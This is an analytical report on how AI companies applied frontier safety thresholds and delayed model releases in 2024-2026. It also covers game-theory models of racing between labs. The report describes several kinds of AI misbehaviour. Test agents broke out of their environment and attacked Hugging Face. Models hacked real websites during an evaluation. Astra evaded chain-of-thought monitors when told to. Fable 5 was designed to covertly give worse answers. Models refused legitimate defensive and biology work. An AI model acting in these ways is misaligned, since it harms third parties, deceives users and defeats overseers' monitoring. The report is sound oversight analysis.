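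Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets "critical capability levels", each describing roughly the least ability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Early-warning tests are meant to detect when a model is approaching a level, so that the company has time to respond. In the February 2025 version, the company presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic had already made its promises conditional on competitors in an October 2024 footnote, but it began presenting safeguards as industry recommendations a year after Google DeepMind did. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, where the danger may begin before any release.

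### How a forecast can trigger a rule

An early-warning test depends on a forecast, because the company has to estimate how much more capable its models will become before the next test. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a margin that allowed for sixfold further scaling. A year later, the company admitted that its methods did not let it predict confidently enough to set this margin, and replaced it with informal estimates.

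The current threshold for automated AI R&D is defined partly by a forecast. A company could meet it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Alternatively, it could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would have had without significant help from AI. That rate must also be double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

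In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grew by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double that rate, two years of progress happen in one, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough to double the rate, because progress also depends on other things.

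It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic clarified this on 8 July 2026. If progress ran at 10 units a year before AI helped, and would now have slowed to 5 without AI but remains at 10 with it, AI has doubled the rate from what it would have been. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress is no faster than before, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which progress keeps speeding up. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic introduced it a week before the cutoff date for the model assessments in its next Risk Report.

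### The declaration of November 2026

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amendment to its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, citing its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models". It did not base the declaration on the behaviour of its existing models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

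A day earlier, Anthropic had published its safety assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. That conclusion is compatible with the other statement, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

The declaration committed Anthropic to little that was new. At this threshold, the company plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. It also plans to keep comprehensive records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Most of these were already goals in its roadmap, and it had launched the security projects by April.

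Better records are needed. Mowshowitz notes that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Under the rules in force before February, a similar doubling would have required much stronger safeguards, and a pause if they weren't ready, unless Anthropic used its exception. In November it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. This is some evidence that a company will speak more openly about a threshold when crossing it doesn't require it to stop.

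It is also unclear which of the policy's other rules now apply. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. If only future models are expected to cross the threshold, this requirement may not apply yet. But Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop". Anthropic should say whether it thinks it is clearly ahead and, if not, which competitors it thinks are close.

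### METR's criticism of the August report

Three months earlier, Anthropic had said it had not met the threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, the company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration, because one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic could defend "less than two" as accurate, but the phrase suggested a clear result when the evidence was too uncertain to show which side of the threshold the company was on.

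METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not. METR did not accuse the company of hiding an obvious crossing. People could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed this early-warning threshold, and the dispute was not about how dangerous the models were. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read METR's later assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

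The February report had similar problems. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that it had not adequately supported this conclusion. Without outside reviewers who could see private material, readers would have had little way of discovering either weakness.

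The reviewers' independence has limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their review of another part of the August report. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. The policy gives reviewers more freedom in compulsory reviews, where they may publish anything that isn't confidential.

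### When an expectation counts as evidence

A company that waits for proof of acceleration will act late, because benchmark scores show the acceleration only after researchers have worked faster and trained a better model. Suppose progress doubles in speed, the scores reveal this four months later, and new safeguards then take six months to build. The safeguards will be ready ten months into the acceleration, when the company has made as much progress as it would previously have made in twenty months. If the company had acted on a correct forecast six months before the acceleration, the safeguards would have been ready when it began.

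Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so the company has to decide how confident it must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that the acceleration will happen. If preparing early brings a net benefit of *B* when the forecast is right and wastes *C* when it is wrong, the company should prepare whenever

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a precaution's benefit when the forecast is right is nine times the waste when it is wrong, a 10% chance that the forecast is right is enough to justify the precaution. If the benefit and waste are equal, the company needs a chance above 50%. Better record-keeping takes little effort, so it is worth starting even when the forecast is fairly unlikely to come true, while a long pause needs stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy uses the word "expect" without giving a probability, so two honest managers with the same forecast could disagree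 about whether the company has met the threshold.

The main drawback is that an expectation is harder for outsiders to check. METR could examine the figures behind Anthropic's past acceleration but could not publish the company's forecasts for future models, which were redacted. The forecast in the November declaration is almost impossible to prove wrong because, as Zinner points out, the declaration doesn't identify the models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when.

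Anthropic's motives are also difficult to judge. The declaration might worry investors about safety, or attract those who want to own part of a company whose AI is improving itself. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic disclosed the news in a legal document, where it can face liability for misleading investors, so it may have acted as much because of securities law as because of its safety policy.

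Anthropic could make such declarations easier to check, without helping its competitors, by giving METR a dated forecast with a probability and the evidence that would count against it. It could then let METR report a year later whether the forecast had come true.

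## Release decisions, case by case

A capability threshold is useful only if it changes when a company releases a model or who can use it. Most of the well-known release delays had causes other than a capability threshold, and the earliest two happened before any AI company had a frontier safety policy.

### GPT-2 and Google's unreleased chatbot

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent prose. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released three larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters. The delay cost OpenAI little money because it had nothing to sell yet, but many researchers accused it of exaggerating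 the danger to get attention.

By August, two graduate students at Brown University had built their own version of the full model with about $50,000 of computing. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that the worry was reasonable, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, because OpenAI did not know what effect generating text on demand would have. OpenAI kept the idea of releasing models in stages. It sold access to its next model, GPT-3, over the internet instead of publishing it, so that it could cut off anyone who abused the model. Critics concluded instead that a company's warnings about its own model are a form of advertising.

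Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021. Such chatbots could give false or offensive answers, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Google's executives had turned down requests to release one because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the leading developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left to found their own company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later, about three years after its researchers had described Meena.

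Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that answered questions directly might draw people away from search advertisements, and Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with one probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google lost its lead by waiting, but hurrying hurt it too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a telescope. The lost lead seems to have influenced the industry more than the botched launch did. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and began releasing models much faster.

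### Mythos Preview and the nine-week wait

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to the safety report it published with the model, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version before letting staff use it widely, to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never done this before. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

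Testers then found that the model could discover zero-days (software flaws unknown to the developers) and write programs to exploit them. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the line of code containing the FFmpeg flaw five million times without detecting it.

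Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale. On 7 April it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It did this so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

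Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards. Automated filters divert risky requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners.

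Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up. If a Mythos-class model on general sale had raised revenue by 10%, the extra revenue over nine weeks would have been about $800 million at the second-quarter rate. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because Anthropic was short of compute that spring and would have had to take machines away from other paying customers to run the model.

Within about two weeks of the restricted release, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to the model through a contractor. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that this "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 2,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach would be about 86%. A gated release can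 give defenders a head start, but it is a poor way to keep outsiders from using a model for long.

Anthropic had correctly predicted that the head start would be short because other companies would soon build similar models. Four months later, OpenAI reported that it might have such a model. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

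### Why Anthropic waited

Cost was another reason, besides danger, to hold Mythos Preview back. A draft announcement that leaked in March described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The prices are consistent with this. Once their free use ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 went on sale at $10 and $50, which is 60% less.

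In April, cost and danger were both reasons to wait, so it is hard to know whether danger alone would have been enough. Of the two, only danger could explain the restriction that remained in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model and the same price, but Anthropic released only the one with strong safeguards to the public. It had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before the launch.

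Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, particularly when its first users include some of the world's largest companies, and Anthropic surely welcomed the attention. But its claims were much easier to check than OpenAI's in 2019. OpenAI was guessing how people would use GPT-2, whereas the maintainers of OpenBSD could see the flaw in their own code. For flaws that nobody had patched yet, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes that let it prove later what it had already found.

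The US government helped to prolong the original restriction but does not seem to have caused it, although Anthropic had discussed the model with officials. Around the end of April the White House opposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were worried about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute. A spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". That is hard to reconcile with the usage limits Anthropic was imposing on other customers at the time, unless it had set machines aside for Mythos.

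Anthropic's written rules did not require the delay either, as the company pointed out in a footnote to its safety report. Its managers used their own judgement to delay the release, and again to end the delay about a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at the company, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The work on safeguards supports this explanation, but a successful launch was also useful to a company about to face investors.

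### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic designed Fable 5 to secretly give users worse answers about how to build powerful AI models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers called this "secret sabotage" and that the company backed down a day after the launch.

Two days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for everyone.

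Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the cause. Researchers at Amazon had got around the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

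Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. The government's testing centre later agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after Anthropic changed them. The public evidence that this technique was dangerous is therefore weak.

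In its order, the government did not explain its concern in detail. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem. It also cites reports that officials suspected Chinese laboratories of using the model's answers to train their own models. Relations were already bad. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *AI #173* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that officials phoned Amodei about the Amazon report and were unhappy when he explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model. The order may have been partly a response to that call.

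Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Mowshowitz had predicted that the company could not fix the problem without broadly weakening the model's programming ability, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. He was half right, since the filter works but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Some users then complained that it refused basic biology questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

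Anthropic's planned share sale helps explain why it was willing to block something it considered minor. Semafor pointed out during the suspension that it is hard to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion while a key product is off the market. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts for businesses, estimated on 18 June that the ban had cut the chance of a listing by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value after a listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Its central estimate hardly changed, because products such as Claude Code could run on other models. The listing went ahead in November, so the lasting cost was probably small.

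### The government's request to OpenAI

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models up to 30 days before release. Before the scheme was ready, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

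OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It told Fortune (2026) that the arrangement was voluntary, but said it would have preferred a different kind of launch. OpenAI had rated the model below its highest level of cyber capability and had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. It would probably have released the model widely if left to itself.

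The government's testing centre examined GPT-5.6 with help from OpenAI's engineers, and Axios reported on 8 July that the limits had been lifted. The restriction lasted 12 days and probably did OpenAI little harm beyond delaying some sales. It also suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason for the Fable order, since officials were worried enough about cyberattacks to restrict a company they had better relations with.

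### The Hugging Face attack and the Astra delay

The same month, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model when agents running on them broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had turned off its normal customer safeguards for the test. It learned of the attack a week later, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. The government had just cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release, but tests of a safeguarded product can't show how safely a company handles the same model without those safeguards.

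The attack also showed that caution can hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but the models refused because the work looked too much like hacking. The company had to use an open Chinese model instead.

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the attack. On 7 August, after tests of its next model, Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cyber capability. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, including limits on the model's access to networks and tools. It kept its largest planned training run, for a future version of Astra, on hold until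 28 August.

In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on the test. In a separate trial, conducted by experts, Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected web browser after the browser opened a single file.

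OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use the most advanced cyber functions.

The extra weeks produced improvements. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore uses filters, watches for repeated abuse and makes Astra refuse more requests from suspicious accounts.

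It also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the working notes that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, so any misbehavior would be harder to catch.

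### Why OpenAI slowed down

Danger was the main reason for this delay, because OpenAI restricted its own work as well as its customers' access. It stopped some training and internal use, which customers would not have noticed without an announcement. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced that outsiders couldn't buy it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's delay might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already withheld a model from sale for such reasons, but it had not announced a similar slowdown in development.

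OpenAI's written rules probably lengthened Astra's delay, because they required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, but they did not start it. A spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time over safety. It is impossible to know how strictly OpenAI would have applied its rules if its agents had not just attacked another company.

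Publicity may have influenced how OpenAI described the delay. Forlini reported that the company wants to sell AI for defence against hackers and sees this as a critical source of revenue. A model officially rated a Critical cyber risk is easy to market to those customers. But OpenAI could have announced the rating without stopping any training, and it says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". There is little sign that Astra was too expensive to serve, as Mythos Preview had been. OpenAI made it more expensive to serve by monitoring all use of the model with tools.

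No public evidence shows that the government ordered OpenAI to wait, but fear of such an order probably encouraged the company to wait voluntarily. OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its best model overnight in June and had itself accepted limits on GPT-5.6. Releasing a more dangerous model a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack would have risked another order.

According to *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". In *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), Nick Mo, a security executive outside the company, argued that criminals already had open models with similar abilities, so limits on Astra would mainly hurt legitimate customers. His objection would be strong if open models matched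 Astra, but even GPT-5.6 Sol was far behind it.

Mo is right that defenders bear some of the burden. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI accepted its limits would block some legitimate security work. John Strand, who owns a security company, had a different complaint. He told Muncaster that AI companies had warned everyone else about safeguards for more than a year without adopting them themselves. The Hugging Face attack supports his complaint, at least about OpenAI's internal testing.

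### When testing had to fit the launch date

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-known case of a company fitting its safety tests around a launch. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had chosen the launch date and that the safety team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks. Staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests had begun. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference.

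OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It also held back some of the model's audio and video features for further work. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that they had finished the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it ran them. In August OpenAI published its results, which rated GPT-4o a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other categories, within the company's limit for release.

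The short schedule therefore does not prove that OpenAI released a model that had failed its tests. But those tests covered catastrophic risks, and some of the most serious complaints about GPT-4o concern its effect on vulnerable users. In 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed safety testing to launch before Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

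Testing also seems to have become quicker in later launches. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that it had automated many of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

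Automation can make a short test as good as a long one, so the number of days spent testing is a rough measure of its quality. Extra time is most valuable for finding mistakes in the tests. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. A company with a fixed launch date might have found them after the release, or not at all.

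### What makes a delay likely

| Case | Who decided | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 9 months | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, and outsiders had already built their own version |
| Google's chatbot | Google | About 3 years | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Mythos-class models | Anthropic | 9 weeks | Anthropic had stronger safeguards and a cheaper model |
| Fable 5 | US government | 19 days | Anthropic added a filter, and the government accepted it |
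| GPT-5.6 | US government, with OpenAI's agreement | 12 days | The government finished its tests |
| Astra | OpenAI | About 4 weeks from the first warning | OpenAI judged that its new safeguards were sufficient |

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI delayed models after seeing them carry out attacks in tests. A working attack is much harder for a manager to dismiss than a forecast that people might misuse fluent text. The delays also gave software developers time to patch the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found, and gave OpenAI time to make Astra refuse more harmful requests. Google had no such plan for its chatbot, so it had no set point for ending the delay and waited until a competitor acted.

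Companies are also more likely to delay a release when they lose little by waiting. Anthropic had the strongest cyber model in April and too little compute to serve everyone, so it gave up less by waiting. Both companies could keep selling older models while they waited. OpenAI had more to lose from a delay in August because Fable 5 was already on sale, which makes it more likely that the Hugging Face attack and the threat of a government order affected its decision.

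These conditions may not apply to other dangers. Cyberattacks are unusual because testers can demonstrate them safely and developers can repair the flaws they exploit. A company worried that a future model might escape its control may never get such a clear demonstration, or may get it too late. Managers would then have to decide based on a forecast. Among these cases, GPT-2 in 2019 is the only frontier model that a forecast alone held back for more than a few months.

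The known cases also make companies look more cautious than they are. A company usually announces a delay, since it has to explain why the model is late and may get credit for being careful. It has no reason to announce that someone asked for another month of testing and didn't get it. The public learned about the rushed testing of GPT-4o and o3 because people involved spoke to journalists. If outsiders heard about every delay but only one in ten rushed launches, then knowing of six delays and two rushed launches might lead them to think that companies waited in 75% of difficult cases, when the true figure would be 6 out of 26, or 23%. Companies could correct this impression by publishing, with every launch, how long each safety test took and whether anyone responsible for safety had asked for more time.

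## How rivalry changes the choice to slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask why two companies that would both rather slow down might not.

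### Two companies and four outcomes

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to wait for better safeguards or race ahead. In the table, a higher number is a better outcome, and A's number comes first.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to show how supporters of racing see the situation. If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by waiting. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited.

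Hassabis and Amodei described a different situation, in which they would pause if everyone else did. If they meant it, racing alone must be worth less to them than waiting together. Suppose waiting together is worth 3 to company A, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and waiting while company B races 0. A should then wait if B waits and race if B races. If *p* is the chance that B waits, waiting is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should wait only if *p* is above 50%. A company that puts the chance at 40% will race, even if it sincerely wants a joint pause.

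The remarks don't prove that this second table is right, because a chief executive who never expects a universal pause loses nothing by saying he would join one.

Even a large danger might not stop two rival companies from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that if a catastrophe would hurt every company equally, whoever causes it, the same harm appears in every outcome. Subtracting 1,000 from every payoff, for example, leaves each company's best choice unchanged. Danger discourages racing only if a company thinks its own choice affects the chance of disaster.

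### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of this problem. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus precaution, wins. The winner's level of precaution is the chance that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with a level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

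The teams also feel some enmity toward each other. At zero enmity, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at full enmity it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where the range of abilities is twice the advantage from dropping all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
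|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make a disaster more likely, and, surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions until the rival would no longer gain by cutting its own further. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether a small cut would win the race, so it has less reason to make one.

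But the teams choose their precautions only once, so no team can slow down, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't.

### Racing and pacing with a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that can respond to each other. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research and institutions improve at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1. This progress raises the threshold for how capable AI can be without danger. If the more capable company passes the threshold, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both companies' profits.

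A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They can race at full speed forever or pace, which means advancing together at the same rate as the threshold. If one is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up.

Take a discount rate of 0.3 and a threshold that rises at half of full speed, so *g* = 0.5. When both companies race, their profits grow at α − β = 0.2 a year. Above the threshold, the yearly hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is a constant λ. If both start level at the threshold, the two strategies are worth these multiples of a company's current yearly profit:

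Pacing: 1 / (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 5

Racing: 1 / (0.3 − 0.2 + λ)

At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.67, so both companies prefer to race. At 0.15 it is worth 4, so both would be better off pacing. The two strategies are worth the same at 0.10.

This calculation compares both companies racing with both pacing. It gives the hazard below which pacing cannot last, but it doesn't give the equilibrium cutoff at which racing ends, because a company controls only its own speed. That cutoff depends on α and β separately. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, there are three regions:

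| Yearly hazard | What can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing | Either company can get more by racing than joint pacing would give it |
| 10% to 20% | Racing or pacing | Each company does best by doing what the other does |
| Above 20% | Only pacing | A company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a time, even if its rival never does |

A leader that paces instead of racing gives up half a unit of capability a year, which costs it about 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of its profit. If its rival slows down too, the leader gets back 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, because it no longer loses business to the rival's improvements, and its net loss falls to 10%. In either case, slowing down is worth doing only if it avoids a hazard larger than the lost profit.

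At a hazard of 15%, the companies can be stuck in a race worth 4 to each, even though pacing would be worth 5. One way out is for each to pace and threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

They also need to slow down early enough. If two equally advanced companies have already passed the threshold, they must pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. At a hazard of 15%, pausing is worthwhile only if it takes less than about a year. If it would take longer, even two companies that trusted each other completely would do better to keep racing.

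Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to justify. If *g* rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%, so racing can no longer last at a hazard of 15%.

### How secrecy undermines restraint

A company can't respond to a rival's speed without seeing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a company develops a capability and when it deploys and reveals it. During the lag, a company can break an understanding to pace and build a lead before its rival notices. The table gives the longest lag at which the companies can sustain pacing in the example.

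| Yearly hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing cannot last at any lag |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 20% or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. In the example, a six-week delay would matter only if the hazard were barely above 10%. But AI R&D automation could speed events up considerably. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, a 13-month lag would shrink to less than six weeks.

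Companies also have the most reason to hide the models that matter most to a race. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the first company with a transformative internal model gains a compounding research advantage. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and interviewees also mentioned pressures toward disclosure, including leaks, the need for revenue and a culture of boasting.

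Armstrong and his colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous, because a leader that knows exactly how far ahead it is also knows how many precautions it can drop. Fudenberg and Koh find that information helps companies pace themselves when it shows whether a rival has sped up, since each company can then keep its side of a bargain. The safest disclosure would therefore confirm a company's speed and reveal little about its position or methods. METR's review of Anthropic came fairly close to this. METR published an estimate of the company's speed, and Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence.

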